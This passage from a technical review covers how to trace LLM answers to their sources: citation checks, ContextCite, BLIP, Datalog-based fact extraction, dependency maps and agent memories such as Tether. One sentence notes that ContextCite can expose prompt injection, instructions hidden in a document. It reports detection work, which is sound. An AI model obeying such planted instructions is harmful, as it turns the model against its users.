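Results are also mixed for deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models in this role. For the strongest ones, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but factual accuracy was only 39–77%. In an earlier benchmark, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's agent and 94% from Claude with search.

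These citation tests measure whether sources support an answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether the sources influenced it. They chose a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have taken it from the passages. A model that repeats the original value is probably relying on what it learned in training. Six small open models repeated the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be classified. For the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation, although every passage now gave a different value.

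An automated support checker couldn't distinguish these answers from the others. Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks can't detect this problem, because a model picks citations that agree with its answer. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, since the altered passages contradicted the answers and a better checker could have caught the mismatch. The conclusion does hold for ordinary use, where a passage usually agrees with what the model learned in training, so a support check can't show whether the answer came from the passage or from training.

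### Ranking passages by similarity

Similarity ranking converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the question or the answer. It then returns the passages with the closest embeddings. This takes little compute, and because it doesn't involve the model that gave the answer, it works on old answers from models that no longer exist.

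Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the part of each document that ranked highest by similarity and checked whether it repeated its original answer. On average across the five collections, it did so in 16% of cases with the top 1% of the text, 37% with the top 5% and 63% with the top 10%. Even when similarity ranking returned a tenth of the document, it therefore did worse than asking GPT-4o to name the sentences.

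*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human-checked links. Its benchmark contains summaries and answers from existing datasets in English and Chinese. The task is to trace each sentence to its source sentences and label the relationship as quotation, compression, inference or other. Three search methods and GPT-4o produced draft links, which eight graduate students corrected over about 510 hours.

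The combined search methods found 77% of the correct source sentences, but only 34% of the sentences they returned were correct. When GPT-4o chose from those candidates, 73% of its choices were correct, but it found only 55% of the sources. Gemini 1.5 Pro with search had the best overall score of the 11 models, 51 out of 100, but it scored under 10 when it had to trace sentences through the documents without search. Models also struggled to label relationships. With search, GPT-4o mislabelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression.

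The scores may favour GPT-4o, since it helped draft the correct answers. The benchmark also can't measure influence, because the tested models didn't write the sentences they traced. Its links show where the content of a sentence can be found.

### Removing text and running the step again

The simplest ablation test removes one input at a time and checks whether the answer changes. It takes one run per input, which is expensive for a document with hundreds of sentences. *ContextCite* needs fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once:

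1. It removes a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and measures how probable the original answer is without them.
2. It repeats this with other random selections.
3. It fits a formula that predicts the probability, on a rescaled axis, by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero.
4. It uses each sentence's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. On three question-answering and summarisation datasets, the method matched or beat similarity ranking and one-at-a-time removal at predicting which deletions would make the answer less likely. It can also expose *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a document. The planted instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

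*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time tests by using a smaller model to estimate the effects, though the estimates are somewhat less accurate. Both methods need the probability of a given answer, which hosted models typically don't provide, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

### Finding a small part of the text that is enough

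Lin and colleagues' own method, BLIP, needs only the model's answers. It looks for a *verifiable provenance*, meaning a subset of the text from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. The whole text always qualifies, so BLIP aims for a small subset. A verifiable provenance is *minimal* if removing any one sentence changes the answer. It is *strictly minimal* if no smaller subset of it gives the answer.

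These definitions can give different results. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer only from these subsets: {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. The subset {1, 2, 3} is minimal, because removing any one of its sentences changes the answer, but it isn't strictly minimal, because sentence 1 alone is enough. A search that removes one sentence at a time, starting from the end of the text, stops at {1, 2, 3} without finding {1}.

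This can't happen if a task is *strongly monotonic*, meaning that adding more of the text to a sufficient subset never changes the answer. To test how often this holds, Lin and colleagues added random sentences from the same documents to minimal subsets. The answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of these larger subsets, depending on the model.

They also call a task *weakly monotonic* if every sufficient subset can grow into the full text one sentence at a time without changing the answer. By their count, about 97% to 99% of tasks have this property. They state that it also makes every minimal subset strictly minimal, but the four-sentence example is a counterexample. Subset {1} can grow through {1, 4} and {1, 2, 4} to the full text, and the other sufficient subsets can also reach it, so the task is weakly monotonic. The proof assumes that the path from {1} passes through {1, 2, 3}, which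 the definition doesn't require. BLIP's results are still minimal, but only strong monotonicity guarantees that they are strictly minimal.

BLIP searches in two phases. In the version that Lin and colleagues recommend, the first phase divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. BLIP then gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives its original answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, BLIP switches to a binary search, which halves the range of possible cut-off points with each run.

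The second phase deletes sentences from what remains, starting at the end. It tries deleting one sentence, then two, then four, doubling the number as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, it goes back to one. It repeats the pass until it can't remove anything more. Because it works backwards, successive prompts begin with the same text, which providers charge less to process.

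On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, removing one sentence at a time from the full text took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. With GPT-4o mini, the two-phase search took 4 to 10 seconds on average and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the question, so an answer with its evidence costs a little over twice as much as the answer alone. The final subsets contained 3% to 11% of the text.

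BLIP's subsets always reproduce the answer because the search rejects any deletion that changes it, so reproducing the answer doesn't show that BLIP found the right evidence. A more informative test used two sets of tables for which the correct rows were known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, while GPT-4o named exactly those rows for 62% to 79%.

The guarantee also depends on a judge model when two answers differ in wording. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 pairs of sentences, but one search can require many judgements.

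Lin and colleagues developed BLIP while working with journalists on a database of police records, where reviewers often had to read dozens of pages to check one answer. Eight study participants rated the usefulness of its evidence 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. A subset that is enough for the model may still be too little for a person. For example, one extract named a "reporting officer" under the heading "Use of force details", and readers couldn't tell whether that officer had used force.

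### When either of two inputs is enough

Ablation tests can go wrong when the inputs contain more evidence than the answer needs, as with the lab report and the certificate for batch 7:

| Documents the model receives | Verdict on batch 7 |
|---|---|
| Lab report and certificate | Sound |
| Certificate only | Sound |
| Lab report only | Sound |
| Neither | Unclear |

Removing either document alone does not change the verdict, so a one-at-a-time test detects no dependence on either. Removing both shows that the verdict depends on having at least one. BLIP would return only one of the two, depending on its search order.

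If either of two documents is enough for the model to reach its verdict, ContextCite would divide the credit between them. In a simplified version that predicts the verdict directly, each document gets a weight of one half, whereas a document that was the only evidence would get a weight of one. But each document would also get one half if the model needed both. The weights therefore can't be used to determine whether the verdict still has support when one document is withdrawn from the pipeline.

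A long document may give the same figure in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as the correct source. A check by two reviewers suggested that the true share was closer to a third.

They then covered the evidence for facts that appeared more than once and asked four models the same questions again. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was covered, but not when every known copy was. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four, 94% stayed correct with only the marked source covered and 53% with every known copy covered. These figures come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model. ContextCite, which they ran on one of the models, gave the marked source about a third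 of the score it gave sources without copies.

One remedy is to find all the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues used a model to look for copies, and for three of the models tested, removing the copies it found had 78% of the effect of removing every copy they had marked by hand. However, when searching whole documents, it found only about half of the pages with copies.

A test that replaces a value can also give misleading results if it misses copies of that value. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles. A model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which made it look as if the model had ignored the passages when it had not. Correcting this roughly halved the rates they measured.

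Trying every combination of inputs would show which are alternatives and which work together, but the number of runs doubles with each input. Four documents need 16 runs, and 30 need more than a billion. BLIP can instead look for several minimal subsets. Finding up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. For batch 7, it might return the lab report and the certificate as separate subsets, matching the minimal why-provenance a database would record. BLIP isn't guaranteed to find every minimal subset.

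Even when removing a sentence changes the answer, the sentence may not be the cause. The model might have given a different answer on a second run anyway, or deleting any text might have had the same effect. An engineer can check both possibilities by repeating the original step and by deleting unrelated text of the same length. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines, 4% to 10% of the answers changed. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the sentence didn't matter. *SELD* (2026), a study of what models lose when software shortens their input, compared deleting key sentences with deleting control sentences. In 63% to 78% of the pairs, neither deletion changed the answer.

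### What a sufficient subset doesn't show

If the model accepts batch 7 from the certificate alone, the certificate is sufficient, but the model may still have relied on the lab report when it had both. Yuan and colleagues point out that hiding either source or both can't reveal which one the model used.

A sufficient subset may also give a person no reason to believe the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly calculates the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 3. A minimal subset could contain only the number 3, which has the right average but leaves out most of the data. In another of their examples, a question asks when a paper was published, and the search returns an entry from that paper's reference list for a different paper published in the same year. The model gives the right answer from this subset, and only a human reader would notice that the evidence is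 irrelevant.

The answer can also be false. If the laboratory tested the wrong batch, its report will still lead the model to conclude that batch 7 is sound. If the model misread the report, the subset will probably contain the misread line, but it won't reveal the mistake.

These limits matter when a pipeline uses a sufficient subset to decide what to re-run. Suppose the subset for batch 7 contains only the certificate. If the laboratory withdraws its report, the model would probably reach the same verdict from the remaining documents, which still include the certificate, so the pipeline may be able to skip the step. But if the laboratory replaces the report with one stating that the batch failed, the new report could overturn the verdict even though the old one wasn't in the subset. Removing text can't reveal this dependence, because the new report didn't exist when the step first ran.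 An engineer has to add or change a document and run the step again to test for it.

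## What is gained when the model extracts facts and a rule engine draws the conclusions?

An engineer needs ablation tests when a model both reads the documents and draws the conclusion. In a hybrid design, the model only turns text into facts in a fixed format, and a rule engine, such as a Datalog system, works out what follows from them. Every step after the extraction then has exact provenance, and the engine can update its results with existing database methods.

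### From a sentence to a retraction

Suppose the lab report on the pump's steel contains the sentence "Batch 7 met the strength requirement in all three tests."

1. The model reads the report with a prompt that lists the permitted kinds of fact, and returns `lab_passed(7)`. The software stores this fact with the sentence, the report's identifier, the prompt and the model version.
2. The engine applies r1 and derives `sound(7)`. The parts list has already supplied `contains(P, 7)`, so r3 gives `acceptable(P)`.
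3. An engineer asks why the pump is acceptable, and the engine returns a derivation tree that ends in the documents:

```
acceptable(P)               by r3
    contains(P, 7)          extracted from o3
    sound(7)                by r1
        lab_passed(7)       extracted from o1, sentence 4
```

4. The laboratory withdraws the report, so the software deletes every fact extracted from it. The engine finds that the supplier's certificate still makes the batch sound, and keeps both conclusions.

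The memo about delivery dates yields none of the permitted facts, so it can't influence the verdict on the pump. After extraction, the facts that influence a conclusion are largely the ones that support it, as in an ordinary program.

The pipeline also has less to re-read after a change, because each extraction has a read set of only one document. When a recall notice arrives, the model reads only that notice and returns `recalled(P)`. Rule r5, which accepts a pump only if no notice lists it, then overturns the verdict without a new search. If the laboratory only corrects a spelling mistake, the model will probably return the same fact, and early cutoff stops the update there.

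A model still does the extraction, so the extraction prompt needs a token in the provenance polynomial. If the model uses one prompt, x, to read both the lab report and the certificate, then c1 = x·r1·o1 + x·r2·o2. If engineers discover that this prompt makes the model misread test results, they can set x to zero, which removes both terms.

### Facts are easier to update than summaries

The model-written summaries in many agent memories are hard to keep current. *MemForest* (2026), a design for agent memory, points out that no rule can calculate the new summary from the old one and a change in the source, so a model has to rewrite it. In two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemoryOS, such maintenance took 91% and 94% of the model time spent building the memory. *MemForest* has the model extract facts from short pieces of dialogue without looking at the existing memory, then compares them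 with the stored facts in a separate step.

Some conclusions, such as the list of important contacts in *MemShift*, appear in no document. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, recommends that agent memories keep versions of their rules and update derived results incrementally, as databases do.

Rules may also change while an agent is working. Soufflé fixes its rules when it compiles a program, whereas the engine in *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) accepts new rules and facts at any time. The agent writes a complete Datalog program, and the engine processes only what changed from the previous one. It then reports which facts now follow and which no longer do. For example, if the manufacturer stopped accepting certificates, the report would list every pump whose approval had depended on one.

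### Tracking what a conversation has established

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, apply the same division of labour to conversations. A language model, which they call the Interpreter, labels each utterance with one or more of eight operations and identifies the claims involved. An ordinary program then updates a *dependency map*, which records what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. The examples here come from an imagined discussion of a failed pump:

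| Operation | Example | Main effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "There is oil under the pump." | Adds an active claim that rests on nothing else |
| Hypothesize | "The seal probably failed." | Adds an active claim with links to its grounds |
| Support | "The oil is right below the seal." | Adds the evidence to the hypothesis's grounds |
| Undermine | "But the seal looks undamaged." | Marks the hypothesis as weakened |
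| Revise | "It wasn't the seal." | Marks the hypothesis as abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "The 'seal alarm' really measures pressure." | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "Agreed, the bearing failed first." | Marks a claim as resolved |
| Question | "Why was the pump so hot?" | Adds an open question |

The map also records who has committed to each claim, which claims attack others, and how plausible the participants find the alternatives. The two most important queries use only the dependency links and the standing labels.

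The first query is the *grounding check*. Before an assistant makes a statement, the program finds the record for its claim and follows the links to everything the claim depends on, directly or indirectly. It accepts the statement only if every record it reaches is active or resolved. If no record matches, the program flags the statement as ungrounded. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no model call.

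In one scenario that He and colleagues wrote, three engineers first blame a shared cache for a wave of failed logins. They abandon the idea when one of them notices that the error messages report expired tokens, which a cache fault wouldn't produce. They later conclude that the login fault overloaded the cache. The check would flag an assistant's later proposal to restart the cache to fix the logins if that proposal were linked to the abandoned hypothesis.

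The *retraction query* follows the links in the opposite direction. It starts with the claims that rest directly on a withdrawn premise, adds the claims that rest on those, and continues until there are no more to add. In another scenario, a team chooses a library for a document editor on three assumptions, one being that a plan for long-running documents is unconfirmed. When the company confirms the plan, the query returns only the decision to use that library, not the designs the team rejected because of a six-week deadline.

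He and colleagues prove that the query finds every claim with a recorded path to the premise and no others. However, a claim with such a path may still have enough support without the premise. Like Tether, the map treats all of a claim's grounds as necessary, so if c1 listed both the lab report and the certificate, the loss of either would leave c1 and c2 ungrounded. Adding evidence with the Support operation even makes a claim easier to lose, because the claim then fails if someone withdraws that evidence. The Interpreter could avoid this by recording c1 twice, once for each document, but it would then have to record c2 twice as well. Truth maintenance systems handled alternative justifications directly.

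### Accuracy on facts that change

The main test of revised facts used a benchmark called FactConsolidation, which gives a system a long list of numbered statements and then asks for current values. Later statements replace between 35% and 40% of the list. A *single-hop* question needs one fact, while a *multi-hop* question needs several linked ones. He and colleagues compared three ways of giving facts to the answering model: the whole list, cut to fit if necessary; the 50 statements most similar to the question; and a selection from the map that left out replaced statements.

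| Model | Single-hop: list | Single-hop: search | Single-hop: map | Multi-hop: list | Multi-hop: search | Multi-hop: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 46% | 98% | 6% | 4% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 76% | 94% | 5% | 8% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 92% | 98% | 5% | 8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 71% | 97% | 5% | 7% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 95% | 98% | 6% | 13% | 74% |

(GPT-4o received the whole list only in the shortest version of the test.)

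The map's selection took up 97 to 174 tokens per question, compared with 753 to 811 for the search and 6,000 to 114,500 for the whole list with the GPT models.

When GPT-4o mini received search results with the replaced statements removed, it answered 98% of single-hop questions correctly but only 23% of multi-hop ones. Removing replaced statements was therefore enough for the single-hop gain, but most of the multi-hop gain came from following links between the people and things named in the facts, such as from a person to a country and from the country to its capital. These links connect facts about related subjects but don't show which facts a conclusion was drawn from, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the system propagates a retraction.

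The answer key is also partly out of date. For 61 of the 400 multi-hop questions, the expected answer could be reached only by using a statement that had since been replaced. For one of these questions, the key gives New Delhi as a capital, although a later statement in the list had replaced it with Grosseto.

A second benchmark, ReviseQA, presents a logic problem and changes its premises seven times. GPT-4o answered correctly after all seven changes in 16% of the problems when given only the text, 24% with search and 35% with the map. The map only selected the premises, and the language model still did the reasoning. If a rule engine drew the conclusions, errors in that step would come from the rules instead.

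### When the model has to extract the updates

The results so far used structured updates, which the program could apply without an Interpreter. For FactConsolidation, 37 hand-written templates parsed the statements. In the *end-to-end* condition, GPT-4o had to produce every update from the raw text.

Accuracy hardly changed on the two shorter FactConsolidation lists, where the three models tested stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their earlier scores. On ReviseQA, the Interpreter removed a premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that required a removal. But these texts are unusually easy to extract from, because they consist of short statements and explicit edits. Extracting the facts from a list of about 6,000 tokens also used 96,600 tokens up front, and it took about 16 questions for the shorter prompts to save that many.

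The gains were much smaller in a benchmark of 20 long, ordinary conversations, from which the Interpreter extracted 53,222 statements and retired 18,696 of them. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. For questions whose evidence had later changed, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with search. For questions whose evidence still stood, it was 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with search, which is no meaningful difference.

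He and colleagues also tested whether models choose the right operations. They measured this with F1, a score that is 1 when a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. In the 13-turn login scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.66 when it received only the operations' names with brief explanations, 0.85 with full definitions, and 0.91 when it could also see the current state of the map. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.59 even with the map.

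Four of the turns changed which claims stood or what the engineers were considering. On these turns, Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels only 30% of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 50%. Mistakes on these turns do the most damage, because a missed "revise" leaves an abandoned claim active and the grounding check will accept whatever rests on it. In a 19-turn scenario about the document editor, Claude Sonnet 4 got 75% of such turns exactly right with definitions alone. Two short conversations are too few for a reliable error rate. Even when the operation is right, the Interpreter may link a claim to the wrong grounds.

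### Perfect retraction from perfect links

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests the kind of reasoning that a dependency map should make easier. The benchmark contains 24 criminal, medical and financial case files, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Some tasks require identifying which conclusions no longer hold after a change and which still do because they have independent support. The best system without access to the benchmark's record of the evidence scored 22.4%.

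He and colleagues ran their retraction query on 64 what-if scenarios from 16 of the files, and it found exactly the right set of affected steps every time. A version that followed only one link from the withdrawn step was right in 13 scenarios. However, they had loaded the true dependencies from the benchmark, and they confirmed that the correct answer in each scenario was all the steps reachable through those dependencies, which is what the query computes. The test therefore shows that the query follows links correctly, but not that the system can find those links in a case file or handle steps with independent support.

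GPT-4o also got all 64 scenarios right when given only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens. With the full record of about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and included one extra step in each of the other three. Once someone has isolated the correct links, even an older model can follow them. The program has the advantage of giving the same answer every time, in less than a microsecond. Finding the links is the harder problem, and He and colleagues don't measure how often their Interpreter recovers them from free conversation.

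### Two small working examples

*I accidentally turned LLM memory into program analysis* (Zomer, 2026) describes Lemmalog, a Datalog engine that serves as an agent's memory. Zomer had used agents to search for software vulnerabilities, and built Lemmalog because after a few hours they would reason from observations that had turned out to be wrong. In Zomer's example, an attacker controls object A, A points to object B, and B belongs to the operating system's kernel, so the attacker can control a kernel object. Two hours later, a debugger shows that A doesn't point to B.

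After a correction, an ordinary memory might contain the original observation, the conclusion drawn from it and the correction, and the model might retrieve any of them. In a Datalog memory, deleting a fact also removes any conclusion that depends on it, unless another derivation supports that conclusion. Zomer designed Lemmalog to keep provenance and to handle retractions and incremental updates, as a program analyser does.

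Winter, an agent that posts on the social network Bluesky, uses Datalog to regulate its conversations. According to *Queryable Doubt*, a post from its own account, @winter.razorgirl.diy, it stores facts about whom it has talked to and what they discussed, and runs them through about 200 Soufflé rules. One rule finds people who share one of Winter's interests and have another that Winter lacks; it returned 57 results. Under another, Winter should stop replying in someone else's thread after four replies. Winter began using such limits after Bluesky labelled the account as spam.

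It is less clear how much the rules affect what Winter does. In *An AI Called Winter*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) wondered whether most of the benefit came from writing the facts down, as making flashcards can teach a student more than reviewing them. Quinn Wilton, who runs Winter, told Lemmer-Webber that the program does run and that the agent seems to adjust its behaviour in response. In its post, the agent attributes about 40% of its Datalog use to real computation, 40% to the effect of writing facts down and 20% to ritual. These figures are weak evidence because they are a model's description of itself.

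In one case that Lemmer-Webber retells, the limit was four replies and the query showed three, but Winter still reconsidered replying. The language model made that decision with the engine's result as only one input, so the choice to stay silent has no exact derivation, unlike the count. Wilton could test the rules' influence by hiding or changing the query result and rerunning the decision.

### Errors in facts and rules

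The engine's guarantees cover only its reasoning from the stored facts, not whether the model extracted those facts correctly. If the lab report had said that batch 7 passed "at room temperature", the fact `lab_passed(7)` would omit that condition, and the engine would approve a pump that runs at 300 °C. The engine couldn't detect the mistake because it has only the facts, but a person who opened the derivation tree could find it by comparing the fact with the sentence in the report.

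Missing facts are harder to find because they leave nothing to inspect. Datalog treats a fact it can't derive as false. If the model overlooks a recall notice, r5 finds no recall and approves the pump, and the explanation correctly reports that no recall is on file. Inconsistent names can cause a similar problem. If one document calls the steel "batch 7" and another "lot 007", the engine won't connect the two facts unless someone has recorded that both names refer to the same steel.

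Rules can also be wrong. *Datalog as Prosthetic Reasoning*, another post by @winter.razorgirl.diy, describes a query that used the name of a rule instead of the fact it derives. The query returned nothing, which looked the same as a finding that Winter had not exceeded its limit. Another rule blocked replies once the count reached three, but compared the numbers as text. Text is compared character by character, so "10" comes before "3", and a thread with ten replies would count as below the limit. According to the post, this comparison works for single-digit thresholds, but the error appears as soon as the count has two digits.

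A mistake in a rule affects every conclusion that uses it, but an engineer can read and test a rule more easily than a prompt. After the engineer corrects it, the engine re-derives all the affected results.

Much reasoning also can't be reduced to rules in advance. A technician might write that a fracture surface "looks unusual". Whether that matters could depend on the type of steel, the pump's purpose and the technician's experience. The manufacturer could add a rule that sends every such remark to a person, or it could ask a language model to judge the remark and store the verdict as a fact. The engine would then track everything that follows from the verdict, but the verdict would need its own read set and perhaps an ablation test, like the output of any other model step.

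## Do language-model agents notice that a stored conclusion no longer holds?

Once a pipeline has the right links, a program can find everything that depends on a failed item. But something first has to recognise the failure, and news of it may be hard to connect with the conclusions it affects. Suppose the laboratory sends a notice that its test press 4 was out of calibration in March. Press 4 produced the strength figures in the report on batch 7, and that report supports the approval of pump P. When an engineer later asks an agent to ship pump P, the agent may miss the connection, because the notice doesn't mention the batch or the pump and the request doesn't mention the press.

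Wang and colleagues, who designed Tether, call this problem the non-locality of invalidation. People announce a failure at its source, but it does its damage several steps away and often much later. A memory could use three kinds of signal to connect the two:

| Signal | Stored items it flags | Effect of the notice about press 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Items worded like the new one | Finds other notes about press 4, but neither verdict |
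| Contradiction | Items that can't be true if the new one is | Finds a note that press 4 was in calibration, but neither verdict, because a badly tested batch can still be sound |
| Dependency | Items with a recorded path to the failed one | Finds both verdicts, if the memory holds every link on the way |

### Similarity and contradiction

Similarity is unreliable even for two versions of one fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested it on Wikidata facts that had changed over time, such as a cyclist's team. Each memory system received the versions in order and then had to give the current one. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions, because the versions name the same subject and match the question about equally well.

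A memory can instead overwrite a stored statement when a new one is similar enough to count as the same fact. This put the current version first for 86% of questions, but for only 51% when later statements shortened the names, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". Matching short names to a list of full ones before storing each statement raised the figure to 71%. Even perfect name matching would only link statements about the same subject, so it wouldn't connect a statement about a press with one about a pump.

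Another option is to keep both versions and rely on the language model to spot the contradiction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models a question with four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements included the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger, newer Qwen3-14B. The obsolete facts were often true in the real world and the updates invented, so the models' general knowledge may have biased them towards the old answer.

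Dates can mislead a model too. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four small Qwen3 models. When the prompt included the correct value from a source such as a calendar, the largest model ignored a plain outdated note, but followed the note every time in the most misleading version of the test, which made the note look newer. When the prompt contained only the outdated note, all four models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. A more capable model would probably have done the same, because the prompt gave no other value.

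Graphiti checks for contradictions when it stores a new fact, and marks any facts the new one replaces as invalid. Murshed found that Graphiti's default search ignores those marks. A contradiction check would also miss the effect of a revoked key, because the revocation doesn't contradict the statement that a library passed verification last month.

### How Tether connects a failure with its consequences

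To study such cases, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of simulated conversation histories about objects such as keys, models and libraries. Each object has numbered versions. A version passes if its own verdict stands and every version it rests on also passes:

pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u₁) and pass(u₂) and …

Here own(v) is true unless something has gone wrong with version v itself, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the versions v depends on. Revoking a key makes own(key) false. The model signed with that key then stops passing, and so does the library that uses the model, even though own(library) is still true.

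An agent can't solve this just by reasoning more carefully. Suppose two memories differ only in whether they record the key's failure. When the agent searches for records about the library, it gets the same results from both memories, none of them about the key, so it makes the same decision. Publishing is wrong if the key has failed, and holding the library back is wrong if it hasn't. The agent can avoid both errors only by checking the library again, which is the work its memory was supposed to save.

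Tether gets around this by using records outside the agent's view:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and a few retrieved records. It writes new records, each containing one fact or one verdict.
2. With each verdict, it lists the exact versions the verdict rests on.
3. When a later request arrives, an ordinary program searches the whole store for versions that have failed, have an unsettled verdict, or have a newer version on record.
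4. The program follows the links from every passing verdict. If they lead to such a version, it shows the agent the verdict as unsettled.

A model infers the links from the transcript. The agent sees only that no passing verdict currently holds, not the links themselves, and decides whether to check again.

Treating a newer version as a warning is a precaution, since the old version may still be fine. In the main test, this rule withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on versions that still passed. A successful check doesn't clear the warning, so the agent may have to repeat it for every later request.

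Tether recomputes withdrawals each time instead of storing them. When Wang and colleagues stored them, the agent published 2.0% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 0.3% with recomputation. The model that maintained the memory had treated the stored withdrawals as if someone had reported them, and it changed 53 of them back to passing. A pipeline therefore has good reason to keep the marks it derives separate from its observations.

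### What the links saved

The main test had 720 requests to publish 2,903 objects across software, research and manufacturing. Each failure came at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermined. The agent could check any object for one unit of cost, but the tool returned only whether the object passed, not why. The agent had instructions never to publish a failing object and to reuse whatever its memory had established. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played every role, including the user.

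FALLOUT scores only whether the agent avoids relying on a stale verdict. MemShift, by Xu and colleagues, also scores the repaired result, while *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) covers repair after someone reports an invalid source.

| Memory | Failing objects published when the failure was upstream | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
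| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Plain facts, with every earlier verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Tether used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Tether differs from the plain fact memory only in its links and withdrawals, so these caused the fall from 62% to 0.3%.

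With plain facts, the agent published 55% of the failing objects one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. When it relied on a stale verdict without checking and had no record of the failure in view, it published 645 of 657 objects. With such a record in view, it still published 199 of 318. Unsafe publications fell to 25% when both the agent and the model that wrote its memory were given the entire store, so a larger window helped but didn't remove the need for the links.

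Withdrawing every earlier verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks. This policy probably looks better on FALLOUT than it would elsewhere, because FALLOUT's failures come late and close together. If failures kept occurring, the agent would end up checking almost everything. A narrower policy withdrew only verdicts on objects that shared a stored fact with the failed one. This worked one step from the failed object, where the agent published 1.4% of failing objects, but further away it published 46% to 57%.

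The benchmark also suits Tether because its pass condition joins grounds only with "and", so it is always correct to withdraw a verdict when any of its grounds fails. Where either of two grounds is enough, as with batch 7, Tether would cause needless checks.

### Why the existing memory systems did worse

Mem0 extracts short facts from conversations and tries to update related ones. In a smaller version of the test, it often combined several objects in one statement and recorded a failure beside the old verdict instead of replacing that verdict. The agent relied on these memories, so it made few checks and published many failing objects.

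Graphiti stores facts as relations between two things, but a revocation often involves only one. Of 240 revocations, 56 produced no fact about the revoked object. Graphiti invalidated only 90 of the 184 earlier facts recording that a revoked object had passed.

A-Mem stores the messages themselves as notes, with keywords and links between related notes. For over 99% of the affected objects, the notes it returned named the failed item, but they ran to about 39,000 characters, compared with about 2,400 for Tether's records. The agent treated A-Mem's notes as background and re-checked most objects anyway.

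The safety of A-Mem and Graphiti therefore came mostly from the agent's caution. In another test, the agent was told to publish anything its memory showed as passing, without checking it. With A-Mem, it published 37% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

### Missing links and missed failures

In the main test, users always stated what an object rested on in the message that asked for its verification, and Tether captured 99.8% of the links. Wang and colleagues also tried putting the two in separate sessions:

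| When the user stated the dependency | Links captured | Failing objects published, Tether | Failing objects published, plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the request for verification | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

When the statement a verdict depended on came before the verdict, the model that wrote the memory had to find that statement by search. It recorded all 274 links for which the search returned the statement, but missed the other 52. Logging what the model read wouldn't have recovered those 52, because it never saw the statements. When the statement came after the verdict, the model had to add a link to the verdict already in the store, and it left out 74 of 236 links even though it could see the verdict.

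The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the recorded chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The risk grows with the length of the chain, because a single missing link breaks it. If a memory records nine links in ten, a chain of three links is complete about 73% of the time (0.9³).

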